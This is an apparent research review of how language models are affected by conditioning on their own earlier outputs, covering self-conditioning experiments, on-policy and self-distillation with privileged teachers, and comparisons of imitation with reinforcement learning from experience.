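After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues think the first recovery teaches the agent something it can reuse. If so, the agent's history would be improving its later behavior, which is the opposite of self-conditioning. But the comparison includes no cases where the agent failed to recover from the first error, and some types of error may just be easier to fix. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when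 they recovered from none.

### Four explanations

A model's past output could harm its later output in at least four ways. A long context may make any task harder, whatever the context contains. The model may copy words or patterns that it finds there. It may infer that the author of the text makes mistakes, and continue as such an author would. Or it may treat its earlier statements as if a well-informed person had made them, and so form false beliefs about the world. The experiments differ in which of these they can exclude:

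| Experiment | Long context | Copying | Error-prone author | Self-delusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum (Sinha and colleagues) | Excluded as the full cause, because harm rose with planted errors at a fixed turn | Possible | Possible | Poor fit, because the prompt contains every number needed |
| Altered count (Serval) | Excluded, because only one number changed | Possible | Excluded, because the model kept adding 1 correctly | Poor fit, because the prompt contains every record |
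| Own error or user's error (Tsui) | Excluded, because the text was the same | Can't explain the difference unless models copy their own text more | Can't explain the difference by itself | Possible in a loose sense, but the question contains what the model needs |
| Failed calls (Gumaan) | Poor fit, because the failed call gained on the correct one | Strongly supported | Poor fit, because most of the effect remained when no message reported an error | Poor fit, because a report of failure should have corrected the belief |
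| Rewritten entry (Pakhomov and colleagues) | Excluded, because the compared histories had equal length | Simple copying excluded, because the correct value was there to copy | Excluded, because the rewriting hid the error | Not tested, because the record itself was false |

The running-sum results are the most open to interpretation. Each turn needs a new total, so a model can't be copying an earlier wrong one, but it could be copying a more general pattern, such as that answers in this conversation don't match the dictionary. Sinha and colleagues compare the effect to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and describe the result as a drift "toward a personality that makes errors". A model that copies a pattern of wrong answers would behave nearly the same here as one that infers a careless author. Attributing the wrong totals to a different speaker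 could separate the two explanations. A model that copies patterns should still do worse, while one that infers what each author is like should not, because the errors would be someone else's.

Self-delusion in the strict sense requires a hidden fact. The running sum has none, because an ideal model could ignore the past answers and recompute the total from the prompt. A real network that must answer immediately can't do a hundred additions at once, so it has to rely on the last total. More computation solves this problem, and the success of the reasoning models is consistent with this.

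### When past errors are fair evidence

A model can sometimes correctly use its own past errors as evidence. The do(a) rule stops a model from treating its own action as a sign of what an expert knew, but the action still reflects the model's skill. A wrong answer is therefore evidence that the model is bad at the task, or that something about the conversation makes it more likely to err.

Suppose that in nine conversations out of ten, a model's answers come from careful text, where 1% of answers are wrong, and in the tenth they come from careless text, where 50% are wrong. Before the model has answered anything, the chance that its first answer is wrong is 5.9%. If two of the first ten answers are wrong, the probability that the text is careless rises from 10% to 54%, by Bayes' rule, and the correct forecast is then about a 27% chance that the next answer is wrong.

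The harm comes from acting on the forecast. A person who notices two errors in ten sums can slow down and check the next one. A model that samples its answer from its own predictions will be wrong about 27% of the time, because that is the probability it gave to wrong answers. Planted errors can also make the model seem less skilled than it is. In a real run the errors are the model's own, so they are sound evidence about its reliability, even if it responds to them badly.

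### A test for self-delusion

To isolate self-delusion, an experimenter would need a fact that the model can't know or work out, and a statement about that fact whose wording stays the same while its source changes. The earlier example of a model guessing that Maxwell wrote a paper would do, if the paper is invented and the prompt lists ten equally likely authors. The experimenter measures how probable the model considers it that Maxwell is the author, under three conditions:

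1. The model made the guess itself, and the record marks it as the model's.
2. The same sentence comes from a librarian who has seen the title page and is right 95% of the time.
3. The same sentence comes from someone who drew the name out of a hat.

A model that reasons correctly should answer 10%, 95% and 10%. A fully deluded one would answer 95% in the first condition as well as the second. Its degree of self-delusion could be measured as

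(p_own − 0.10) / (p_informed − 0.10),

where p_own and p_informed are its answers in the first two conditions. If the model answered 61% after its own guess and 95% after the librarian's statement, the result would be 0.6. The third condition is necessary because the studies by Tsui and by Chen and colleagues show that changing the speaker can change a model's behavior even when neither speaker knows anything special.

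Those two studies come close to this test, because they keep the wrong claim identical and change its apparent source. But they use problems that the model could solve for itself, and the other speaker has no private information. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their own earlier outputs more favorably than identical outputs that the experimenters attribute to other models. This shows that apparent authorship affects a model's judgment of quality, but not that the model treats its own guess as information about the world.

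Two recent papers suggest ways the test could mislead. The librarian's statement has to influence the model, or there is nothing to compare with. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three Qwen models could almost always identify which of two sources had the better record, but swapping the records changed their choices by at most 4 percentage points. The names must also be arbitrary, because *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's typical errors spread especially easily when an outside source repeats them. If the model was already more likely to answer Maxwell, the librarian would seem more persuasive than he should.

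The model must also recognize which words are its own. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) asked 25 models who had written the previous message, and only seven recognized their own messages by the study's standard. The model might also treat a planted guess as an accident. Experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggest that some models compare what they wrote with what they had been about to write. Letting the model make a real guess, then copying that sentence into the other two conditions, would avoid this problem.

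Even then, a model might stick with Maxwell only because people seldom contradict themselves from one sentence to the next. Asking it to bet would help to distinguish consistency from belief. Suppose the model can pay a small fee to see the title page before it bets on Maxwell. It should pay whether the name came from its own guess or from the hat. If it pays only when the name came from the hat, it has treated its own guess as knowledge.

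## What does training on a model's own outputs repair, and what if its teacher knows more?

On-policy distillation applies the idea of DAgger to text. A student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model scores every token. The student therefore trains on prefixes (the text so far) that it wrote itself, including its mistakes, which should reduce compounding errors. Whether this also helps with self-delusion depends on what information the teacher has that the student lacks.

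### A score for every token

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, described the training of a student model as imitation learning with an expert who can answer questions. A round of training has four steps:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes an answer of T tokens.
2. For each token t, the teacher receives the prompt and the student's first t − 1 tokens, and gives a probability for every possible next token.
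3. The program measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each point and averages this over the answer.
4. It adjusts the student to reduce the average, and the next round starts with new answers.

Write p for the student, q for the teacher and sₜ for the prompt plus the student's first t − 1 tokens. The loss is

L = average over the student's answers of (1/T) Σₜ D(q(· | sₜ), p(· | sₜ)),

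where D is usually one of two forms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

- Forward KL, Σₐ q(a) log(q(a)/p(a)), is large if the student gives little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher.
- Reverse KL, Σₐ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), is large if the student gives much probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

A student too small to match its teacher tends to spread its probability too widely when trained with forward KL, and to settle on a few of the teacher's options when trained with reverse KL. Either way, training treats the student's text as fixed while adjusting the student. Like DAgger, it corrects each choice without accounting for how that choice affects the text that follows.

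Agarwal and colleagues used a teacher with about 3 billion parameters and students with 77 to 800 million. On summarization, training the students on their own outputs improved them 2.1 times as much as distillation from fixed texts did. The ratio was 1.7 on translation and 1.9 on arithmetic. All the students had already learned the task from examples, because a teacher can give useful feedback only on answers of adequate quality.

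Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report by an AI company, made the method widely known. The company first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 400,000 worked answers from another model, after which it scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation with reverse KL then raised the score to 70%. The company extrapolated that training on worked answers alone would take about 2 million of them to reach 70%, and 9 to 30 times as much compute. The report also cites results from the Qwen team, whose student reached 74.4% with on-policy distillation and 67.6% with reinforcement learning, which took ten times as many GPU hours.

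The report also shows that a teacher's score measures how likely a token is after the student's text, not whether the token is right. In one example, the student had to work out how many whole ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan. It treated the puzzle as plain arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher, which solves the puzzle correctly on its own, gave low probabilities to the words that began each error. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from everything before it.

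### Prefixes the teacher would never write

On-policy distillation moves part of the mismatch from the student to the teacher. The student trains on its own text, but the teacher has to continue text it would not have written. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured the effect with a 0.6-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher. When the teacher took over early in a student's answer, it often reached the right result, but the later it took over, the closer its accuracy fell to the student's.

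Training on only the first 30% of each answer worked at least as well as training on all of it, while training on the last 30% taught the student very little. The study attributes this to the teacher's worse guidance on unfamiliar text. But even a perfect teacher might add little near the end of an answer, after the student has made the important choices.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, checked the scores on final answers directly. They counted a score as wrong if it would make the student more likely to write a wrong answer or less likely to write a right one. By this measure, 30.6% of the scores from a 4-billion-parameter teacher were wrong, compared with 50.6% from a 235-billion-parameter teacher. The larger teacher lowered the probability of 97.8% of right answers and 96.6% of wrong ones. Some of the smaller teacher's errors may be legitimate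 predictions, as in the ice-cube puzzle, where a wrong answer was likely after wrong reasoning. That can't explain why the larger teacher also marked down nearly all the right answers.

The students improved anyway. Training only on answers with wrong scores worked about as well as training only on the others. Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher and applied the same fixed penalty to the 20% of tokens that the student had given the lowest probability. This worked as well as ordinary on-policy distillation. Giving those tokens a fixed reward instead made the student collapse into garbled text.

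If this explanation is right, much of the benefit comes from making the student's unlikely choices rarer. That would reduce compounding errors by preventing the first slip, without teaching the student to recover from one. But these tests used only one small Qwen model and only mathematics problems. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) warns that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the training signal is random, an effect researchers have not found in two other model families. It also notes that AIME has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves a single-run score by more than three points.

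A teacher can also make repetition worse. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Branching On-Policy Distillation*, found that students often kept writing after their final answer. The teacher's scores don't reliably stop this, because a teacher given a repetitive prefix may predict more repetition. In their mathematics tests, on-policy distillation averaged 25.8%, below the 33.1% for a student trained on the teacher's own answers. Adding a loss that trained the student to stop after its answer raised the on-policy score to 38.9%, though comparing this with the 33.1% is not quite fair, since the student trained on the teacher's answers did not get the extra training.

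*When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a fault can arise. Many programs score only the token the student wrote, so if the teacher prefers a token that the student almost never writes, the student gets almost no chance to learn it. In one case, the student and the teacher preferred different tokens for ending a text. Training strongly suppressed the student's end token without teaching it to use the teacher's, and the student began to ramble. The two models' probabilities still overlapped closely, because the teacher also gave a high probability to continued repetition. Ordinary training on the teacher's answers beforehand helps, because it makes the student more likely to write the teacher's preferred tokens. Using forward KL where the student gives those tokens little probability also helps.

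How much a teacher's guidance helps also depends on whether the student is already succeeding. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) had students continue from many points in their answers to see which next tokens led to success. They then scored how well the teacher's guidance matched the best direction, from −1 to 1. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student answering yes-or-no questions, the average was 0.058 on wrong answers and 0.001 on right ones. The teacher helped more when the student was failing, but even then most of its guidance was irrelevant. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adds that a higher-scoring teacher helps only if it reasons in a way compatible with the student's and offers abilities the student has not already met in training.

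### Writers who know more than the model

A student model can learn a better way to reason from its teacher, but it can't learn to use information that only the teacher has. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a version of this problem in a 2023 lecture at Berkeley. He pictured a language model as a store of facts held with varying confidence. In this picture, fine-tuning on example answers teaches the model a simple rule for turning those facts into replies. If an example states a fact the model doesn't have, the model learns to answer anyway, and if an example says "I don't know" about a fact it does have, it learns to hold back. The people who write the examples can't see which facts the model has, so they can't avoid both errors. Training on a stronger model's answers has the same effect.

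In the earlier example, a paper has ten equally likely authors. If everyone who writes about such papers has seen the title page, none of them writes "I don't know who wrote this". A perfect imitator that hasn't seen the page therefore gives each name a probability of 10% and an admission of ignorance a probability of zero. It then picks a name and states it as flatly as the people it learned from. The model's probabilities are accurate, but it states the name with more confidence than they support.

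Self-delusion begins only if the model then treats the name it guessed as evidence. Schulman's problem makes that step more likely to do harm, because the guess looks exactly like knowledge.

Later experiments support parts of the argument. Thinking Machines cite a 2023 study by Gudibande and colleagues, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, as evidence that students can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues varied how many of the training answers contained facts new to the model. The model learned these facts slowly, and as it learned them, it made more errors about things it had known before. Kang and colleagues found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) that a model's replies to unfamiliar questions resemble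 the replies it saw for unfamiliar questions in training. When those replies were "I don't know", the model learned to give that answer too. This suggests imitation can teach a model to admit ignorance, but only if someone first finds out what the model doesn't know.

On-policy distillation doesn't automatically solve the problem. If the student writes "I'm not sure" about who the author is, a teacher that knows would probably not have written that, so its score trains the student to admit uncertainty less often.

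### Matching an average teacher

Since early 2026, many researchers have studied on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher and student are the same model and differ only in the information they are given. The student is given a mathematics problem and writes an answer. The teacher is also given the correct solution and scores the student's answer token by token. Information that the teacher has during training but the student lacks when it is used is called privileged information.

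Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, and Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, both prove what the best possible student learns from such a teacher. Let R be the privileged information and s the student's prefix. The teacher's probabilities q(a | s, R) depend on R, but the student must use the same p(a | s) for every R. Let q̄(a | s) be the teacher's average probability for token a over all the values that R could have, given the prefix. The expected forward KL is then

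E[KL(q‖p)] = E[KL(q‖q̄)] + KL(q̄‖p).

The student can't change the first term on the right. The second term is zero exactly when p = q̄, so the best student matches the teacher's average.

In the author example, a teacher that has seen the title page always names the right person. Averaged over ten possible title pages, it gives each name a probability of 10%. The student can't see the title page, so the best it can do is match this average, and a loss of log 10, or about 2.3, remains however long it trains. It learns to state one of the ten names at random, without indicating that it is guessing, because the teacher never expresses doubt.

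With reverse KL, the best student instead matches a rescaled geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities, which favors tokens the teacher never gives a very low probability. Suppose the teacher gives the right author 95%, an admission of ignorance 1%, and each other name an equal share of the remaining 4%. The student then admits ignorance about 12% of the time, compared with 1% under forward KL.

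The average also depends on who wrote the prefix. When the student has guessed an author, a good teacher would begin a correction nine times out of ten, so the student learns to doubt its guess. On-policy training with an informed teacher can therefore remove self-delusion, as counterfactual teaching does, but only if the teacher corrects the student's text instead of continuing as if it were right.

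### Rescuing failed answers

Hossain and colleagues measured how much a model gains from seeing the solution. They cut off a small Qwen model's answers at various points and let the same model continue, with and without the solution in its prompt. When the original answer had been wrong, the model reached the right result in 77% of cases with the solution and 37% without it. With only the final result in its prompt, it succeeded in 61% of cases, and with the solution to an unrelated problem, in 32%. When the original answer had been right, the model succeeded in 99% of cases with the solution and 95% without it.

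The solution helps most where the student has gone wrong, which is also where the teacher relies most on information the student can't see. About 72% of the answers used in training never reached a correct result, mostly because they hit a length limit.

A capable enough student could work out the solution to a mathematics problem from the question, unlike the contents of a title page. The gap between the informed and uninformed versions should therefore shrink as models improve. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the informed version rescued 67% of failed answers and the uninformed one 50%. The benefit of self-distillation also shrank as models grew, from a gain of 3.05 points in average competition score at 1.7 billion parameters to 1.98 at 4 billion and 0.14 at 8 billion.

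Hossain and colleagues then trained only on correct answers. They sampled eight answers to each problem, chose the shortest correct one, and showed the teacher another of the student's attempts in place of the solution. The gains were 3.64, 3.84 and 3.19 points, although most of these figures come from a single training run. This result can be reconciled with Armandpour and colleagues' finding that guidance is better on wrong answers, because a teacher can push in a helpful direction on a failed answer for reasons that the student can't reproduce later. Choosing correct answers also ensures that the student practices on answers that end, which may account for part of the improvement.

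The solution may contribute less than these experiments suggest. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) trained some students with a teacher that was given no solution. The teacher still differed from the student because it reasoned at length in a "thinking" mode, while the student answered directly. When later tested in thinking mode, students taught without a solution had gained 1.80 points, those whose teacher was given the answer to a different problem had gained 1.67, and those whose teacher was given a polished solution had gained 3.10. The extra 1.30 points from the polished solution were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

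Hossain and colleagues found a similar pattern in the teacher's probabilities. In the smallest model, the thinking mode accounted for 55% of the difference between teacher and student, and the solution's content accounted for about 30%. Self-distillation may therefore work largely by making abilities from one mode available in another.

### Words of doubt

An informed teacher has little need to reconsider a step, which lowers its scores for words such as "wait", "but" and "check" in the student's answers. Zhang, Chow and colleagues found that, on average, every type of solution they showed the teacher made these words less likely, and so did the final answer alone. Training on these scores could make the student less likely to correct itself, since "Wait" prompted models to correct themselves in Tsui's experiments.

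Kaur and colleagues had proposed that this pressure against expressing doubt explains why self-distillation can harm models that reason at length. Zhang, Chow and colleagues reproduced the harm. With the same teachers and solutions, students in both model families tested improved when they trained on short, direct answers but got worse when they trained on long, thinking-mode ones. But the teachers discouraged words of doubt in both kinds of training, so this pressure alone can't explain the difference. Weakening the loss on those words also barely changed how often the students used them, and the pressure's part in the harm is still unproven.

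A student can become less certain about its next word while its text expresses less doubt. In the author example, the student spreads its probability over ten names, but its answer contains no sign that it is a guess. Hossain and colleagues measured this spread, called entropy, in their smallest model. It reached 0.70 under standard self-distillation and 0.49 when they trained only on correct answers. The higher figure fits the theory, since the average of different teachers' predictions has at least as much entropy as those predictions have on average. But the training program also capped each token's contribution to the loss, which removed more than 90% of the pull toward tokens that the teacher preferred. The cap may have caused some of the rise in entropy.

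Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DOPD*, saw the opposite. When they gave hints only to the teacher, the student improved slightly faster at first, then got worse as its entropy collapsed. They describe reverse KL as the common choice in this kind of training, and its tendency to settle on a few options may explain the difference. They call the underlying mistake a "privilege illusion", in which a teacher looks more capable but is only better informed.

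### One hidden bit

Feng and colleagues constructed an example in which a perfect teacher teaches its student nothing. The task is to write T bits, each 0 or 1, and an answer passes if all its bits are the same. The student starts out choosing each bit by a fair coin flip, so it passes with probability 2^(1−T), or about 0.2% for ten bits. The teacher sees the student's whole answer in advance but uses only the last bit, B, which it writes at every position. When it writes a whole answer itself, every bit is B, so it always passes.

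Now the teacher scores the student's answers. If the student has written 0, 1, 1 so far, those coin tosses give no information about the last one. In half of the answers that begin this way, B is 0 and the teacher gives 0 a probability of 1, and in the other half, B is 1 and the teacher gives 1 a probability of 1. On average, each gets a probability of one half, which the student already assigns. The same is true of every other prefix, so training doesn't change the student.

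Plain imitation would solve this task. Half of the teacher's own answers are ten zeros and the other half are ten ones. A clone trained on them learns to choose the first bit at random and then repeat it nine times, so it always passes. The clone treats its own first bit as evidence of what the teacher saw, which is the inference behind self-delusion. That inference does no harm here because the bits only have to agree with each other.

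A small change to the game reverses the result. Suppose there is a real coin under a cup, and an answer passes only if its tenth bit matches the coin. After each bit, a light indicates which side is up, but it is right only 75% of the time. The teacher can see the coin and writes its value every time.

The clone again learns to repeat its first bit, because the teacher's answers never change partway through. It ignores the lights and passes half the time. A student that trains on its own answers learns to use the lights. Its own bits carry no information about the coin, but the lights do, so the teacher's answers, averaged at each prefix, match the probability of each side given the lights so far. After three lights that agree, the probability of the side they indicate is 27/28, or about 96%. By the tenth bit the student has seen nine lights, and it passes about 92% of the time.

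| | Clone of the teacher's own answers | Student trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| All ten bits must be the same | Passes 100% of the time | Passes 0.2% of the time |
| The tenth bit must match a hidden coin | Passes 50% of the time | Passes about 92% of the time |

Conditioning on its own output therefore helps a model when the output only has to be consistent, and misleads it when the output has to match an outside fact. Many tasks require both consistency and accuracy. For example, a model writing a proof should keep the notation it began with, but it shouldn't treat a lemma it guessed as true.

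Feng and colleagues try to make the teacher give advice the student can follow. Their method, PAST, shows the teacher the student's whole answer and the solution, then trains the teacher to fix failed answers while staying close to what the student would write. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this raised the average competition score from 42.8% under standard self-distillation to 48.4%. The score rose by only 0.6 points when the teacher was shown the whole answer but not trained, and by 0.1 points when it was trained without being shown the whole answer. In a single run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the full method improved the score by only 0.8 points.

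Another approach is to train on the informed teacher's own runs, as the clone does in the coin games. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, did this with agents that plan trips and help customers of an online shop. One network serves as both teacher and student, but as the teacher it also sees hints from a stronger model's successful run. The program rewards the teacher for success and penalizes it for actions the student would be unlikely to take. The student then learns from the teacher's runs. This worked better than the usual sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, even when that sequence had access to the stronger model's written reasoning. Training on the student's own runs, with a reward for success and a penalty for departing from the informed teacher, outperformed the usual sequence only in some cases.

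The penalty on the teacher matters because a customer's order number is an outside fact. If the hints contain the number, the teacher could enter it without looking it up, and a student that copied this behavior would have to invent one. The student would give a very low probability to an order number that appears nowhere in its own context, so the penalty should push the teacher to look it up.

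## Is there something that only acting for oneself can teach?

Experience can give a learner four things that are hard to get by watching:

- situations that its own errors create
- outcomes of actions that no demonstrator took
- evidence free of a demonstrator's hidden knowledge
- a measure of its own ability

Other agents' records can sometimes supply everything on this list except the measure of ability, which requires a record of the learner's own attempts.

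### What other agents' records can supply

A model learning to drive can learn as much from a record of someone else's car a meter off the center of its lane as from a record of its own car in that position. But whoever collects the records has to guess which errors the model will make. DART estimates them from an earlier version of the model, and a network trained differently may make different errors.

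A learner can also find out about outcomes from someone else's records. If a recorded player has pulled arm 4 of a slot machine many times, the learner can see how often it pays without pulling it. The records don't help with an arm that nobody has pulled, unless the learner has a rule for working out the result, as Pomerleau had for camera views he had never recorded.

Records can also provide clean evidence if the recorded agents had no private knowledge, like the slot-machine players who didn't know which arm was best.

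Ability is different because it is a fact about the learner. Suppose the short road between two cliffs in Ross and Bagnell's example takes 10 minutes, the safe road takes 20, and each crash counts as 1,000 lost minutes. For an expert who crashes once in 1,000 trips, the short road averages 11 minutes, so the expert should take it. For a learner that crashes once in 20 trips, it averages 60 minutes, so the learner should take the safe road. The learner can't work out its own crash rate from recordings of the expert, even with a million trips.

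Douglas and colleagues studied the opposite error, in which a model avoids a good plan because the players in its data would have made mistakes in the later moves. They suggest that training language models on their own outputs, as developers do when they use human feedback to build assistants, may help partly by correcting both this error and self-delusion.

### Two players, one stream of data

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein yoked pairs of kittens together so that both saw the same scenes but only one controlled their movement. Only that kitten learned to use its sight properly. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney ran a similar experiment with Atari games in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used networks that estimate how much future reward each action will bring and usually take the action with the highest estimate. An "active"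 network played the game, while a "passive" network of the same design trained on the same recorded play in the same order but played only when the researchers tested it.

The passive network generally did much worse across a set of 57 games. The two networks initially differed only in their random weights, but after 100 million steps of play, they ranked different actions highest in more than three-quarters of situations on average.

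Suppose the active network begins by overrating jumping, while the passive one overrates ducking. The active network jumps, gains nothing and lowers its estimate of jumping. It seldom ducks, so the shared data contain little about ducking. The passive network's estimate of ducking therefore stays too high, and it ducks when it gets to play.

Ostrovski and colleagues tried several ways of closing the gap. A larger store of past play helped somewhat but mostly delayed the failure, and more training on the same data made the passive network worse. Giving the passive network the same target values as the active one helped only a little, except in easy games such as Pong. In another test, they copied a trained network, let the original keep playing without further training, and trained the copy on the original's play. The copy started out playing well, but its performance collapsed in all but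 the easiest games.

Adding the passive network's own play to its training data worked much better. The gap narrowed substantially when 10% to 20% of the data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50%. Its own play also made the data more varied, but so had the larger store of past play, which helped much less. This suggests that the network mainly needed to see the results of its own mistakes.

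Self-delusion can't explain the gap, because both networks saw the same screen and neither had private knowledge. The experiment also shows more about learning from rewards than about behavior cloning, since a clone that only had to copy the active player's moves would not need to estimate the value of ducking. Richer records can replace much of the missing experience. When the passive network learned to reproduce the active network's estimates directly, the gap shrank greatly and in some games closed.

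### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) make a much broader case that imitation loses something. They accept that imitating people can make a model competent at many tasks, but they think it probably can't make one superhuman in many important fields. They argue that developers are running out of human data that could still improve a strong model, and that human data by definition don't include new theorems and inventions. A fixed method of generating artificial data would help only for a while, because a strong agent would outgrow it, whereas an agent's own experience becomes more advanced as the agent improves.

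They also object to rewards based on what people expect to work. If an expert rates each action before seeing its consequences, the agent can't discover a good strategy that the expert underrates. They prefer to measure what happens, for instance by asking people whether a cake tasted good instead of having an expert judge the recipe. Copying human reasoning has a similar limit. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and it would need experiments to find out that this was wrong.

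Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs. They also cite AlphaZero, which found new strategies in chess and Go.

These examples strongly support the claim about outcomes nobody has recorded. They don't show that every learner must do its own searching, since another model could learn from AlphaProof's proofs once they exist. Both examples also come from fields where a program can check every attempt with little computation. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind did not move from simulations to open-ended problems, but they expect agents that use computers and measure real results to do so.

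### Learning to experiment from someone else's experiments

A model can also read about experiments that others have done. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this could teach an agent to run its own experiments. Each task had five variables, and the causal links between them differed from task to task. An expert program set each variable in turn and measured the effect on the others, then used the results to make one target variable as large as possible. The agent learned by behavior cloning from records of the expert and never acted during training.

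In the training records, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test tasks, either D was the best variable to change to raise E, or the best variable to change affected E through D. The agent still earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy much better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value so far. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even in combinations missing from its training records.

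Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. It had to change objects to find out whether color, shape or texture determined the reward. The four worked examples in its prompt covered only two of these features. Chinchilla could apply the method to the third only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

Imitation works here because the expert started each task knowing no more than the agent, and based its final choice only on results that appear in the record. Follow-up experiments showed that the agent still has to act at test time, since only watching the variables was not enough. Lampinen and colleagues stress that their tasks were small and simple, and they expect agents that also train by acting to learn more robust strategies.

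### Learning from whole histories of learning

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used records of beginners instead of skilled experimenters. The researchers ran a reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved everything each learner did, from its first clumsy attempts to its skilled final ones. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from a stretch of this record covering several attempts.

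In one task, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a room of 81 squares. The training records covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions. In new rooms, the transformer improved from attempt to attempt until it was nearly optimal, although its weights no longer changed. It learned each room in fewer steps than the algorithm it had imitated, but that algorithm's final performance was slightly better.

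A transformer trained only on records of fully trained experts failed to explore or improve in most of the tasks. An expert that already knows where the key is walks straight to it. A model that imitates the expert may treat its own walk toward a corner as evidence that the key is there, which would be self-delusion. If it finds nothing there, it is also in a situation that never appears in the expert's records. The experiment doesn't show which problem did more harm. Beginners' records help with both, because they show a learner searching, failing and returning to the right square after finding it.

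Laskin and colleagues found that the model's context had to hold two to four attempts for the model to learn nearly optimally. A context that is too short could bring self-delusion back. If the recorded learner found the key in an attempt that no longer fits in the context, its knowledge of the key's location becomes a hidden cause of its later actions. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) describes inconsistent or poor decisions in complex tasks that depend on distant context. The quality of the histories also matters. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) notes that histories from noisy learners may better reflect real use but can make it less clear what the model should learn.

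### Supervised and reinforcement learning in language models

Comparisons of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in language models provide a larger test. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then changed the rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. These are its scores under the changed rules, as the percentage of games won or of navigation steps correct:

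| Task | Starting point | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The supervised model may have kept giving compass directions in the navigation test, which would explain why it did so badly. In reinforcement learning, the model practiced on its own answers, received a score, and read messages from a checking program that let it revise wrong answers. The results can't show which of these differences from supervised training helped. Chu and colleagues also found that the model needed some supervised training first to keep its answers in the right format.

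Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that the amount of data can explain much of such a gap between reinforcement learning and supervised training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training on one correct answer per problem did worse, but reinforcement learning had used eight answers per problem. Supervised training almost caught up when it used about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, and did about as well when roughly 98,000 incorrect answers were added. Hou and colleagues suggest that incorrect answers helped because they often contain correct steps, and that larger datasets helped because they include more of the rarer solution methods.

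The best training data came mostly from a version of the same model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. With the largest datasets, training on a mix of 90% answers from that version and 10% from a bigger Qwen model gave better results than reinforcement learning itself. The supervised model didn't have to practice, but it relied on answers from a version that had. Unlike the passive Atari network, it could copy finished answers and didn't have to work out the value of untried actions from rewards.

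### Keeping old skills

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps its old abilities rather than whether it gains new ones. Training on its own answers helps a model keep old abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared four training methods on science questions. Two used the model's own new answers and two used fixed answers from elsewhere, and one method in each pair also pushed the model away from wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own answers preserved old skills better, so the penalties for wrong answers were not the main reason.

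Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how little the model has to change. Suppose it solves a problem by method A 30% of the time, by method B 9% and by method C 1%, and fails the other 60% of the time. If it learns to match the distribution of its own correct answers, it will use the three methods 75%, 22.5% and 2.5% of the time. If it learns from someone who always uses method C, it will use only C. Either way it is always right, but the KL divergence from the old model is log(1/0.4), or about 0.9, in the first case and log(1/0.01), or about 4.6, in the second.

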